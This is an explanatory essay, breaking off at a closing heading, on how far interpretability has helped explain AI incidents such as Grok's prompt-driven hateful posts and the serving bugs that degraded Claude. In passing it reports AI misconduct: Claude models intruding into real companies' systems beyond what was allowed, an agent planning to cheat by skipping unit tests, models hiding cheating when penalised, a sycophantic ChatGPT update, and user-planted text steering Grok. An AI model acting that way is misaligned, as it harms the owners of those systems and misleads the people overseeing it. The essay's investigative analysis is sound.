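# How much interpretability has contributed to published AI incident postmortems

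## What would count as interpretability contributing to an incident postmortem?

A postmortem is a written account of what happened in an incident, what caused it, and what the people responsible changed to prevent it from happening again. Software companies write them after outages. In 2025 and 2026, AI developers also published them after chatbots posted hate speech or flattered their users, and after AI agents broke into other people's computer systems. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains a model's behaviour using the numbers computed inside it as well as its inputs and outputs. Researchers might therefore use it to find out why a model misbehaved. How much it can add to a postmortem depends on what the postmortem has to explain, which varies greatly between incidents.

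In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, posted a string of antisemitic replies. The explanation that followed, preserved on software developer Simon Willison's blog (2025), described "multiple ablations and experiments", meaning that investigators removed parts of the bot's instructions and observed what changed. They singled out three lines, including one that told Grok to be "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". An apology in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) attributed the problem to a code update "independent of the underlying language model". xAI removed the old code and rewrote the prompt, without needing to examine the model's internals.

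In four incidents, Anthropic's Claude models gained unauthorized access to real companies' systems during hacking exercises, after Anthropic had told them they had no internet access. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic first explained the attacks by saying that Claude seemed to have mistaken real targets for part of a simulation. It later withdrew this explanation, writing that "we should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed". Its evidence had been Claude's own statements. Deleting a line from a prompt does not settle whether those statements were sincere, but interpretability researchers try to measure what a model represents internally while it writes "this is a simulation".

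### Causes near and far

Google's *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter on how the company's engineers learn from outages, says a postmortem should record the incident, its impact, the response, the root causes and the follow-up actions. Senior engineers check whether the root cause is "sufficiently deep" before a draft circulates. The chapter also says postmortems should blame nobody, because you can't fix people but can fix systems and processes. That distinction fits a language model poorly, because the model made the mistake, as a person might, but its developer can retrain it.

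AI companies have adopted the postmortem format. Anthropic promised a technical postmortem in *Model output quality* (2025), a status log from a period of degraded answers, and then linked to it there. Willison (2025) compared OpenAI's explanation of why an update had made ChatGPT sycophantic, or excessively flattering, to a good outage postmortem, except that the incident was "an AI personality bug".

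Accident investigators distinguish several kinds of cause. NASA's glossary of safety terms (2018) defines a proximate cause as the event that directly produced the outcome and whose removal would have prevented it. A root cause is an earlier event or condition, usually an organizational one, whose removal would have prevented both the outcome and the steps leading up to it. A contributing factor may have helped cause the outcome, but removing it alone would not have prevented it. All three definitions depend on whether the failure would still have happened without the factor in question. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) describes the same test in European Commission guidance on serious AI incidents, where direct causation means that the harm would not have occurred "but for" the AI system.

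More than one factor in the Claude intrusions passes that test. A misconfiguration had left the exercises connected to the open internet, and Anthropic believes the incidents would not have occurred without it. But the harm also depended on the models attacking the systems they could reach, and a model that stopped to check would also have prevented it. In Grok's case, xAI called a code update the root cause, but on NASA's definition it looks more like an intermediate cause, because something earlier had allowed deprecated code to reach a live bot. That doesn't make xAI's account wrong, since developers can trace an incident's causes back to different depths. Interpretability can help at only some of those depths, and it cannot explain why somebody left a network connection open.

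NASA's emphasis on organizations is also a little narrow for AI. Even in a well-run company, a reward signal or a batch of training data can be the earlier condition without which the failure would not have happened.

### Four places to look

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts causes into system factors (how developers trained and built the agent), contextual factors (the task, tools and information it encountered) and cognitive errors (failures to observe, understand, decide or act properly). Grouping the same causes by where an engineer would have to look for the fault helps in judging interpretability's contribution.

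The prompt and settings are the easiest place to inspect because any fault there is in readable text. A system prompt contains standing instructions that the developer puts before every conversation, and settings control things such as which tools the model may use and whether it can reach the internet. Investigators usually find the fault by listing what changed shortly before the trouble began and then undoing those changes. Grok's team noticed the bad replies on the morning of July 8, and Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that the team traced them to an update made at about 11 p.m. Pacific the night before.

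The serving software can also cause an incident. This is the code that carries text to the model, runs the model on servers and returns the answer. For agents, it includes the scaffolding that connects the model to its tools. Ezell and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that fails to correct a bug because it never sees all the error messages in the terminal. The model may be handling the input it does receive correctly. Investigators can look for such faults in server logs, deployment dates and side-by-side runs of the same model on different machines. An explanation that goes no further than a prompt, a setting, a routing rule or serving code is a configuration explanation, and it doesn't cover the trained model.

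Faults in training data and rewards are harder to find, because nobody can read what a model has learned line by line. The standard example is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with several other changes. Its "early assessment" was that changes which had each looked beneficial may together have made the model sycophantic. Ezell and colleagues point out that the cause was not obvious even to OpenAI. Investigators can compare versions of the model from before and after the change, or search the training data. Retraining with one ingredient left out gives the clearest answer, but it is expensive.

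The remaining place a fault can lie is the trained model's own computation, the intermediate steps that turn a particular input into a particular output. It is more useful to place a fault here only when investigators have the prompt, the logs and the training records and still cannot tell why the model did one thing and not another. Otherwise every failure would in one sense qualify, including Grok's posts, because a model wrote them. Internal methods examine this computation directly, while transcripts provide only indirect evidence about it.

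These categories overlap. When a model flatters users, both the bad reward it was trained on and the computation that now produces the flattery are causes. Ezell and colleagues face the same problem with reward functions, which are part of the system but also encode the goal of the task. They recommend putting each factor in the category that best helps identify a remedy. By that rule, the flattery belongs under training, because a developer would change the reward.

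### Evidence from behaviour

Behavioural analysis works from transcripts, from the model's answers to questions, and from experiments that change its input.

Investigators normally start by reading what the model wrote. For many models this includes a chain of thought, the reasoning they write out before they act, which can reveal a plan plainly. Ezell and colleagues cite an evaluation in which an OpenAI agent wrote out its plan to cheat by skipping unit tests (small automatic checks on code). But a chain of thought is still output, and Anthropic cautions that models do not always put into words everything that affects their actions. Ezell and colleagues also cite evidence that penalizing a model for reasoning about cheating can lead it to hide the behaviour.

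An investigator can also ask the model follow-up questions by cutting a transcript off at some point, inserting a question and sampling the reply, as if a person had interrupted the run. The reply depends a good deal on the question's wording. Anthropic found that "What's going on?" often drew a different response than "Are you connected to the real internet?"

If restoring the previous version makes a fault disappear, the change contained the cause. OpenAI's rollback of the flattering GPT-4o update could tie the problem to that release, but not to a specific part of it, because a rollback removes every part at once. Removing prompt lines one at a time can identify a more specific cause. If hateful replies stop when a sentence is removed and return when it is restored, that sentence is a cause, though there may be others.

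Resampling applies the same logic to a single episode. Investigators rerun the model from a chosen point in the transcript, often with the text edited, and count how often its behaviour changes. In one of the Claude runs, the model stopped its attack after recognizing a real company's name. When Anthropic reran the model from that point, the model stopped in only 5.5% of reruns, and in none when Anthropic replaced the name with a fictitious one. So the name affected whether the model stopped, but stopping was unlikely even with the real name.

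### Evidence from inside

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer, it computes a long list of numbers, called an activation, for each piece of text. Internal methods read or alter these activations.

A probe is a small classifier trained to detect one property from a model's activations. Researchers could train one to tell whether a model is working on a real system or a simulated one, then run it on an incident transcript in which the model kept writing that nothing was real. A reading of "real" would show that the information was present in the model, but not that the model used it.

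Unlike probes, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) don't need a target chosen in advance. An SAE breaks an activation into a small number of active features, each a direction or pattern that tends to go with one concept. People label the features by looking at the texts that activate them, and these labels are guesses that may be wrong. Someone investigating a flattering chatbot might compare the versions before and after an update and notice that a feature labelled "praise" had become much more active.

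An attribution graph shows which features drive other features and, ultimately, the output. For a hateful reply, the graph might lead back mainly to an instruction in the system prompt or mainly to an earlier post by a user, and these two causes would need different fixes.

In steering, researchers add a feature to a model's activations or remove one while the model runs, then observe the effect. If suppressing a feature for "this is only an exercise" made a model abandon an attack, that would be evidence that the feature helped produce the attack rather than merely accompanying it. Steering is the internal counterpart of deleting a line from the prompt. A finding from a probe or an SAE can support a causal claim only when backed by an intervention of this kind. Anthropic's investigators also used two newer tools to read activations from the Claude transcripts: natural language autoencoders,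 which turn an activation into a written description, and the template lens, which scores how closely an activation resembles those that usually precede a given word.

The main argument for examining a model's internals is that the evidence does not depend on the model's account of itself, an advantage that resampling shares. Anthropic makes this argument but still trusts the chain of thought and follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. That ranking seems sensible in general, but it is awkward for an incident in which the model's account of itself was in doubt.

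### Grading the contribution

It is easy enough to check whether a postmortem mentions an internal method. To judge whether the method mattered takes a scale with four grades:

1. *Absent*: the developer reports no internal evidence, and nobody else has supplied any.
2. *Applied only afterwards by others*: the developer reports none, but outside researchers later examined the model, or a similar one, for the same fault.
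3. *Supporting*: the developer reports internal evidence, and it agrees with or qualifies a conclusion that other evidence already carries.
4. *Decisive*: without the internal evidence, the published cause or the chosen fix would have been different.

Internal evidence is decisive if, without it, the developer would have named a different cause or made a different repair. This test applies NASA's thought experiment to the investigation instead of the accident. For example, a chatbot's insults might fit two explanations equally well, a careless prompt and a bad batch of training data. If an SAE comparison points to the data, and the developer retrains the model when it would otherwise have edited the prompt, the comparison is decisive. If deleting the prompt line had already stopped the insults, the same comparison would be supporting at best.

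This test is strict, and in one respect unfair to interpretability. When two independent lines of evidence are each sufficient, removing either one leaves the conclusion unchanged, so neither counts as decisive. Behavioural experiments usually take fewer resources and come first, which makes the internal work look redundant. An internal finding might also point investigators to the cause, which an ordinary experiment then confirms, and the final write-up might mention only the experiment. If a developer reports that the internal lead came first and that nobody would have run the experiment without it, the lead deserves the higher grade. The scale gives no extra credit for speed or added confidence, which are valuable but don't change the cause or the fix.

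### What the published accounts leave out

The grades depend on published accounts, and companies choose what to publish. Ezell and colleagues note that AI incident databases are voluntary and usually lack sensitive material such as an agent's chain of thought. If plain text is rarely published, activations will be published even less often. A grade of "absent" therefore describes only the published account. A developer may have run probes, found nothing and left them out, or found something and kept it private. Published accounts can also overstate interpretability's contribution, since a company with a large interpretability team has a reason to display its work even when a log file had already explained the incident.

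Early accounts probably also favour quick methods. Anthropic says its July analysis was limited because it wanted to disclose the incidents promptly, and its internal evidence appeared only in the later assessment. OpenAI presented its explanation of the sycophancy as an early one.

Regulation may make the accounts more consistent without making them more informative on this point. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, from act legal, lists a root cause analysis among the items to report, covering the model's outputs and the factors behind them. But when Ezell and colleagues examined a draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI in 2025, the EU had not yet described how a developer should conduct such an analysis or what information to base it on.

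## What explained Grok's system-prompt failures in 2025?

xAI explained three Grok scandals in 2025, and each time it blamed text fed to the model, not the model itself. In none of the three did it report evidence from inside Grok, so interpretability's contribution to these accounts is absent. That matters little if the prompts explain everything, and for the first two incidents they very nearly do.

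### Two edits without review

In February 2025, soon after xAI released Grok 3, users on X asked it to name the platform's biggest spreader of disinformation and to show the instructions behind its answer. Euronews (2025) described one archived conversation in which Grok called Musk only "a notable contender", then showed an instruction to "ignore all sources" that said Musk and President Donald Trump spread misinformation.

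An instruction recovered this way needs confirming, because a language model can invent a plausible prompt as fluently as it can repeat a real one. xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin confirmed this one, saying an employee had pushed the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation" (Fortune, 2025). xAI reversed it after users complained (The Decoder, 2025). xAI gave no start or end time, though Fortune described the censorship as brief. When Euronews' fact-checkers asked the question again, Grok answered "Elon Musk" without hedging.

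On May 14, Grok started telling X users about "white genocide" in South Africa, a largely baseless claim about attacks on white farmers, in reply to questions on other subjects. heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* reports that this went on for several hours. Before xAI offered an explanation, the AI researcher Matthew Guzdial told 404 Media that making a model spread one person's ideology quickly isn't easy, but that changing the system prompt could do it. His reasoning suggests that when a model starts raising the same topic overnight across unrelated conversations, someone has probably edited its instructions.

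xAI soon said as much. VentureBeat printed the company's statement that at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time somebody had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt, directing Grok "to provide a specific response on a political topic". A time that precise presumably came from a change record. xAI named nobody and left out the line itself. Grok gave users a version that required it to treat the genocide story as real even when answering unrelated questions, but xAI didn't confirm that wording.

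Without the missing text, we can't tell how much of the incident the prompt explains. If the line told Grok to bring up the topic everywhere, the prompt explains all of it. If the line only prescribed an answer to questions about South Africa, then something in the model made Grok apply a narrow instruction to unrelated conversations, and the prompt explains about half of the incident.

By NASA's definitions, the prompt edit was the proximate cause, and the root cause was that one employee could change a live prompt without review, as in February. To address this, xAI began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and promised extra checks on prompt changes and a round-the-clock monitoring team. An account of Grok's activations would not have improved any of these measures.

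### Sixteen hours in July

Grok's antisemitic replies of July 8 were probably not caused by xAI's public edit to its prompt over the July 4 weekend, though that was the obvious explanation. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) noted that the edit told the bot not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims. On the morning of July 8, before xAI had shut the bot off, *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported another new instruction, to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased.

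xAI blamed different text. *groks instructies*, a partly Dutch web page, preserves the company's full statement. The late-night update of July 7 had changed "a code path upstream of the @grok bot", and the software began appending a set of retired instructions to what the model read. People outside the company noticed before xAI did. 80,000 Hours' *MechaHitler*, a video reconstruction by a careers nonprofit, describes Polish users getting obscene political replies on Tuesday morning, European time, where Grok had been neutral the day before. xAI noticed only when morning came in California, despite the round-the-clock monitoring it had promised in May. It disabled the bot's replies at 3:13 p.m., some 16 hours after the update.

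Several of the eleven appended instructions look harmless, such as the one to reply in the language of the post. Through testing, xAI singled out three: the line about offending the politically correct, an instruction to reflect the post's "tone, context and language", and one that began "Reply to the post just like a human, keep it engaging". xAI concluded that together these three led Grok to put engagement ahead of its values and to reinforce whatever users had already written in a thread, including hate speech.

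xAI deleted the whole set, rebuilt the surrounding system, ran simulations of the posts and threads that had triggered the failure, and added monitoring and pre-release checks. The following month its head of legal affairs, Lily Lim, told members of Congress in a letter obtained by Jewish Insider that the incident was "a bug, plain and simple" and that there had been "no alterations to model parameters, training data, or fine-tuning".

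When a user asked Grok about the antisemitism, it replied that Musk's "recent tweaks just dialed down the woke filters". This explanation roughly matched the public prompt edit and the news coverage of it, but not the cause xAI later found, so relying on it would have misled investigators.

### Deleting a line is an experiment

The ablations deserve more credit than they usually get in discussions of interpretability. An investigator takes a thread that provoked a hateful reply and runs the same model on it many times, with a given line in the prompt and then without it. Everything else stays fixed. The effect of the line on that thread is then

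P(hateful reply | line present) − P(hateful reply | line removed).

If Grok behaves very differently with and without the line in its system prompt, the line passes the "but for" test. This test doesn't require a theory of how the model works, and a probe alone could not establish the same result.

The many runs are essential because Grok's behaviour varied a good deal that day, so a single clean reply after a deletion could have been luck. 80,000 Hours describes Grok praising Hitler when baited, then calling him a genocidal monster when asked to follow up.

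Deleting one line at a time can also mislead investigators when lines work together. If two lines are each enough to produce the hateful replies, removing either one alone changes nothing, and a careless investigator will conclude that neither matters. If the replies require all three lines, removing any one stops them, so each line looks like the sole cause. Testing combinations of lines helps avoid both errors. xAI published no counts from its ablations, so nobody outside the company can say whether the line about political correctness was mostly responsible for the replies or needed the other two to produce them.

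The February evidence was less controlled. Euronews asked Grok its second question after xAI had removed the instruction, but by then days had passed and the posts and web pages that Grok could search had changed too. This hardly matters, because the prompt edit was confirmed. By the time of the July simulations, xAI had rebuilt the system as well as deleting the instructions, so the simulations tested the repair as a whole, and only the ablations could separate the effects of individual lines.

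### A habit with no line behind it

On July 11, days after the antisemitic posts, Willison (2025, *Grok*) reproduced another, stranger fault in the newly released Grok 4. He asked it for a one-word answer on which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. The visible reasoning trace showed Grok searching X for Musk's posts on the subject and noting that his stance "could provide context, given his influence". Grok then answered "Israel".

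Willison found no instruction to look up Musk's views. Grok readily repeated its system prompt, which contained an instruction to search for sources representing all sides. Neither that prompt nor the instructions for its search tool mentioned Musk. When Willison asked who "one" should support instead of who "you" support, Grok responded very differently, running five searches and producing a long comparison table. Willison's best guess was that Grok knew xAI had built it and that Musk owned xAI, so when asked for its own opinion, it often checked what Musk thought. It didn't always do this. For another user, Grok searched for its own earlier statements and answered "Palestine".

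xAI gave much the same explanation on July 15. It added a line to the prompt that began "Responses must stem from your independent analysis". A second line dealt with a related fault, in which Grok, asked for its surname, searched the web and came back with the "MechaHitler" meme left over from the previous week. Willison noted that xAI later tacked the words "even when asked" onto that second instruction, which suggests that the first wording hadn't held.

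xAI revised the system prompt to correct this behaviour, but the prompt had not caused it. Nobody had told Grok to consult Musk, so the tendency must have come from training, or from how the trained model combined a few facts about itself. xAI seems to have agreed. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) quotes a developer's comment in the revised prompt saying that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works". Outsiders had diagnosed the fault from Grok's behaviour alone, using a readable trace and the effect of changing one word in a question, but they could establish only that the model tended to consult Musk's views, not why.

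### Was the July explanation complete?

Members of the House of Representatives doubted this explanation before they received it. In their July letter, they asked why a reasonable observer shouldn't conclude that the posts reflected "biases or patterns embedded in its training data and model weights". Lim replied that the underlying model "remained unaffected throughout", which addressed whether the model had changed, but the lawmakers had asked what was in it. A model that hasn't changed can still be unusually easy to prompt into praising Hitler.

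The model itself may also have changed. An 80,000 Hours video cites "decent evidence" that xAI had quietly released a new reasoning model over the preceding weekend. The video isn't reliable on every point (it says that xAI never officially explained the Musk searches), but Futurism relayed a similar claim about the model. A person who had worked closely with Grok models told The Information that the underlying model probably had no Nazi tendencies, but that a new version on X appeared to lack some basic controls usually added after the first phase of training. If so, the prompt and the model changed within days of each other. xAI's ablations would still show that the three prompt lines affected the model it tested, but not that the older model would have posted the same things.

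Interpretability might have helped explain why a few bland lines in the system prompt, such as "Keep it engaging", led Grok to praise Hitler. xAI said Grok was mirroring its users, but Engadget reported that Grok made some of the Nazi references without any such prompting, which mirroring doesn't explain well. The lines may have brought out an edgy persona that Grok had picked up in training. Or, as 80,000 Hours speculates, Grok may have been finding its own viral posts through live search and copying them.

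Attribution graphs could in principle distinguish these explanations, but xAI published no such analysis of Grok. A copied reply should trace back mainly to the search results rather than the user's posts, and a learned persona should appear as a group of features that the three lines activate whatever the thread is about.

A model's fixation on one topic has had an internal cause before. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* compared the May incident with Golden Gate Claude, a version of Claude in which Anthropic identified and amplified the internal features for the Golden Gate Bridge. The model then worked the bridge into a love story. This looks much like Grok bringing up South Africa, so a user can't tell from the symptom alone whether the cause is in the prompt or in the model.

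xAI didn't need interpretability to stop the posts. The system-prompt explanation was enough to end the incident, and xAI had the bot back within days. Tracing features through a large model would have taken longer and would not have changed the urgent decision.

The explanation of July 8 did not adequately account for the risk that remained. In February 2025, after Grok had named Musk and Trump as deserving the death penalty, xAI added an instruction to stop such answers, but according to 80,000 Hours, users got around it with a little prodding. In July, Musk spent several hours trying to fix Grok's politics through the prompt and gave up. Willison noticed that Grok 4's prompt still permitted politically incorrect claims, although xAI had apparently removed that permission from Grok 3's prompt because of the antisemitic posts. Whether the permission was safe depended on the new model's dispositions,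 which the explanation did not cover.

The easiest next step would have been a behavioural test. xAI could have given the same eleven instructions and the same threads to the older Grok, the newer one and a competitor's model, and counted the hateful replies from each. If all three behaved badly, the instructions were dangerous for almost any chatbot. If only the new Grok did, its training had a problem, and researchers would have had a well-defined question to investigate with interpretability tools. In *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism*, Rosen, Lankford and colleagues (2025) made a similar request, asking whether tests before the May and July updates had shown any signs of antisemitism. Lim's reply to the House members mentioned "extensive evaluations", but the passages that Jewish Insider published give no results.

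Grok had more incidents in 2026, but they have added little explanation. In August, IBTimes UK reported that users had got the bot to post offensive messages by planting text in their X profiles. xAI had deleted the old instructions a year earlier, yet text written by users could still control a reply. This is consistent with a lasting weakness in how Grok treats what it reads, but xAI had newer models by then, and careless assembly of the prompt could produce the same result. Days later, some users received strings of unrelated words, which xAI called "a rare temporary generation glitch", according to The American Bazaar's *Grok users report nonsensical responses from the chatbot* (2026). xAI did not explain the cause, and TechCrunch's reporters could not reproduce the fault.

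## Could looking inside the model have found the serving bugs that degraded Claude?

In August and early September 2025, Claude gave some users noticeably worse answers than before. Developers speculated that Anthropic was throttling the service or had quietly changed the model, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*. On September 17, Anthropic published a postmortem that blamed three bugs in its serving software. Grok's hateful replies, a few weeks before Claude's decline, had instead come from lines in a prompt. Anthropic's postmortem used no evidence from inside the model, so interpretability contributed nothing to the published explanation. It is hard to see how it could have contributed much, since at least one of the bugs, and probably two, did its damage after the model had finished computing.

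### Three bugs in a month

The earliest bug caused Anthropic's routing software to send some ordinary Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for a longer context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). The share was small at first but reached 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, on August 31, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). *Anthropic full postmortem* (Kellogg, 2025), an engineer's reading of the postmortem, adds that the routing was "sticky", so a session that landed on a wrong server tended to stay there. Some users would therefore have seen a persistent fault while others saw none.

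The next bug was a misconfiguration of servers that used TPUs, Google's AI chips. It caused an error in how Claude generated tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model produces one after another. Claude started inserting Thai or Chinese characters into replies to English prompts and making obvious syntax errors in code. Kellogg traces this to a performance optimization that led the servers to pick low-probability tokens.

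The last bug affected the step that chooses each token. A language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the serving code keeps the k most likely (the "top k") and draws one at random. Anthropic used a fast, approximate version of this step on TPUs. A latent bug in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip, sometimes made this step drop the most likely token. Kellogg attributes the fault to a mismatch between 16-bit and 32-bit numbers.

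The dates below come from InfoQ's article, Anthropic's status log and the timeline in FAUN.dev's *Anthropic Unveils Three Infrastructure Bugs Behind Claude's Performance Issues*. The sources differ by a day on when the Haiku 3.5 fault ended.

| Bug | Models and dates | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to long-context servers | Sonnet 4, August 5 to September 4 | New routing logic on September 4, on Google's Vertex AI by September 16 and on Amazon's Bedrock by September 18 |
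| Misconfigured TPU servers | Opus 4 and 4.1, August 25 to 28; Sonnet 4, August 25 to September 2 | Rollback on September 2 |
| Faulty top-k step | Haiku 3.5, August 26 to September 4; Opus 3, until September 12 | Rollbacks on September 4 and 12 |

### Why diagnosis took weeks

Each of these bugs would have been easier to find on its own. Anthropic wrote that they produced "different symptoms on different platforms at different rates". It runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and TPUs, so two people could send the same prompt to the same model and one could get a good answer and the other a bad one. Anthropic's head of reliability, Todd Underwood, wrote in a LinkedIn post quoted by InfoQ that the service had also had capacity and reliability problems for much of July and August, so users already had other reasons to complain.

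Anthropic's own tests missed the decline. The company said this was partly because Claude "often recovers well from isolated mistakes" (quoted in Willison, 2025). A coding test that checks only whether the finished program runs will give full marks to a model that wrote a wrong token and then corrected it.

Privacy rules slowed the work further. Engineers had limited access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback, so they often couldn't read the failures they needed to reproduce. Interpretability would not have solved this problem, because a model's activations carry much of the content of the text it is reading, and some tools can turn them into written descriptions. A company that restricts access to conversations would therefore have to restrict access to activations too.

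Users were mostly responsible for breaking the deadlock. Anthropic credited "detailed community reports" with helping it identify and isolate the bugs it announced on September 9. Three days later it was still expanding the list of affected models, adding Opus 3. Rolling back the misconfiguration also tested whether it was the cause. For the compiler bug, engineers had a short program that reproduced the fault outside Claude. Mike Hearn complained on Hacker News that this program only printed its results and that Anthropic seemed to have no proper unit tests. His complaint was reasonable, because a test could pass a few known probabilities to the top-k step and fail if the largest one went missing, without using any conversations or a model.

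### After the model has finished

Suppose Claude has written "The meeting is on" and the model gives three candidates for the next token: "Monday" with probability 0.5, "Tuesday" with 0.3 and "Friday" with 0.2. The faulty step drops "Monday". The remaining probabilities add up to 0.5, so the software divides each by 0.5 to make them sum to one:

- Tuesday: 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6
- Friday: 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4

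The model gave "Monday" a probability of 0.5, as it would have on a healthy server, but the user reads "Tuesday" and concludes that Claude has got worse. An investigator who captured the activations at every layer up to the calculation of that probability would find nothing wrong, and a probe or a sparse autoencoder would give the same readings as before the bug.

The next token is a little more complicated because "Tuesday" goes back into the model as input. The later activations will differ from those that would have followed "Monday", but they are still correct for the text as it stands. An interpretability tool might detect some sign that the model was processing an unexpected word, but this would be only weak evidence of a bug, since typos and odd word choices are common in the text that models process.

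An easier check is to feed the finished transcript to a healthy copy of the model and look up the probability of each token that Claude wrote. If the server always dropped the top candidate, Claude would never pick it in ten steps like the one above, which would happen by chance only about once in a thousand tries (0.5 to the tenth power). An intermittent fault is harder to detect. If the server dropped the top candidate 1% of the time, the share of top candidates chosen would fall only from 50% to 49.5%, and the investigator would need roughly 90,000 such tokens before the drop reached three standard errors.

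Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, reduce the noise by fixing the random draw. Many serving programs choose a token by adding a random number to each candidate's score and taking the highest total. Anyone who knows the seed, the number that determines those random draws, can repeat the choice on a trusted copy and measure the gap

δ = (ℓ_h + T·g_h) − (ℓ_c + T·g_c),

where h is the token the trusted copy would choose, c is the token the server returned, ℓ is the model's score for a token, g is the random number added to it, and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness counts. With T = 1 and the logarithms of the three probabilities as scores, random draws of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.9 give totals of −0.29 for "Monday", −1.10 for "Tuesday" and −0.71 for "Friday". "Monday" should win. A server that has dropped it returns "Friday" instead, and the gap is 0.42. On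 a healthy server the gap is nearly always zero, because more than 98% of tokens match exactly.

Karvonen and colleagues tried this on a simulated bug similar to Claude's, in which, 1% of the time, the software picked evenly among the top 2 or top 32 candidates instead of using the model's probabilities. The method detected both versions on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. On a larger one, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the average gap could not distinguish the top-2 version from ordinary variation between machines, but a score that gave more weight to rare large gaps could. They cite the Claude incident as a motivation but describe it somewhat inaccurately, attributing the Thai and Chinese characters to the lost top token.

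### Comparing numbers without interpreting them

The investigator only subtracts the trusted copy's numbers from the model's and doesn't need to know what any of them represent, so none of this is interpretability. The same applies when engineers compare activations across machines, even though interpretability research also works with activations. If layer 12 produces very different numbers on a GPU and a TPU for the same text, something is broken in one of them, whatever layer 12 does.

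Such comparisons can find faults that are hard to find from the output alone. *Ekka* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a bug in vLLM, a widely used program for running models, that lowered the score of Google's Gemma 3 on one benchmark by nearly 30% without producing an error message. On a question about a sandwich order, the model still wrote fluent working but answered $100, while a reference program gave $29. Developers spent months on wrong diagnoses before they found that vLLM was limiting how much earlier text every layer could use, when only some layers should have had that limit.

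Their system automates the search. It runs the suspect program and a trusted one on the same text, matches up their parts, and computes for each part

R = ‖X_T − Y_R‖ / (‖X_R − Y_R‖ + ε).

X_T is the suspect program's output, X_R is the trusted program's output at the same low precision, Y_R is the trusted output at full precision, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The denominator measures ordinary rounding error, so a working part scores close to 1. In tests, 99% of working parts stayed below about 1.4, while faulty ones scored from 3 to more than 1,000. The system looks for the first part where the ratio rises and stays high. On 17 real bugs, it ranked the faulty part in its top three 80% of the time on a single attempt, at about $30 a case.

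Comparing activations would not have helped Anthropic find the top-k bug, since Karvonen and colleagues point out that activation checks "fundamentally cannot verify the sampling process itself". Engineers would have had to compare the tokens or test the top-k step alone. Whether comparing activations would have exposed the TPU misconfiguration depends on where the error entered. If Kellogg is right that the servers simply chose unlikely tokens, the activations were fine in that case too. The method had the best chance of finding the routing bug, because a long-context server may well compute different activations for the same prompt. But a server log that records which machine handled the request would show the mistake faster, and Gu and colleagues say their own method is poorly suited to this kind of traffic-handling bug.

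Machines that are working correctly can also produce different outputs from the same input. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits, and occasionally that changes a token. Yuan et al. (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, measured how outputs diverge across hardware and precision settings, and reduced the divergence by storing weights in 16 bits but doing all the arithmetic in 32. A company comparing outputs across three kinds of chip would get many false alarms if it didn't allow for rounding.

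Interpretability tools need these checks too. *Undercurrent* (2026), a software library that runs probes on live models, has to pass a test before each release showing that two serving programs give it the same activations to within one part in a thousand. If the library captured the wrong activations, the error would be about as large as the activations themselves, and the probe's result would be meaningless.

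### Ruling out a changed model

Anthropic could check the suspicion that it had swapped the model much more simply than by analyzing the model's internals. A model's weights are a file, and engineers can compare the file on a server with the approved one in minutes by computing a checksum, a short code that changes if any part of the file does. For the TPU misconfiguration and the top-k bug, matching checksums would have ruled out a changed model sooner than any study of features could. Users could neither compute checksums nor study features, because Anthropic doesn't release Claude's weights.

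It is less clear whether looking inside the model would have found the routing bug. Kellogg presumes that the long-context servers ran a version of the model with somewhat different training. If that guess is right, some users were talking to a different model, and both a checksum and a comparison of features would have detected the difference, but not the routing error behind it. An investigator who found unfamiliar features in the misrouted answers might have looked for a training problem, when the model was working as intended and had received requests meant for other servers.

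Looking at the model's computation would have been most informative for the stray characters, because the same symptom can have different causes. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 also answered in the wrong language, for a reason unrelated to serving code. An investigator can tell these causes apart by replaying the conversation on a healthy server and checking the probability the model assigns to the first foreign token. If it is very low, the serving code introduced the token. A high probability means the cause lies in the model or its input, and interpretability is then worth the effort.

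This test might miss a serving bug if the model continues from the bug's output. The following month, users reported that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, sometimes switched languages mid-sentence. In one case it explained some code in English and then finished in Korean. Tibo's *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (2025) traced the problem to a bug in constrained sampling, which restricts the tokens a model may choose so that its output fits a required format. The bug produced a token sequence unlike anything the model had seen in training, and the model continued from there. On replay, the Korean might look like the model's own choice unless the investigator went back to where the sequence first turned strange.

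OpenAI found the language bug through ordinary engineering. It moved all its employees to the same setup as its customers, removed more than 60 optional settings, and changed its feedback command so that engineers could trace a bad conversation to the exact hardware that produced it. It also compared the raw tokens reaching the model across months of software versions and found two extra newline characters, which were harmless. The bug affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions, and the team found no single large cause for the complaints.

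### ChatGPT's gibberish

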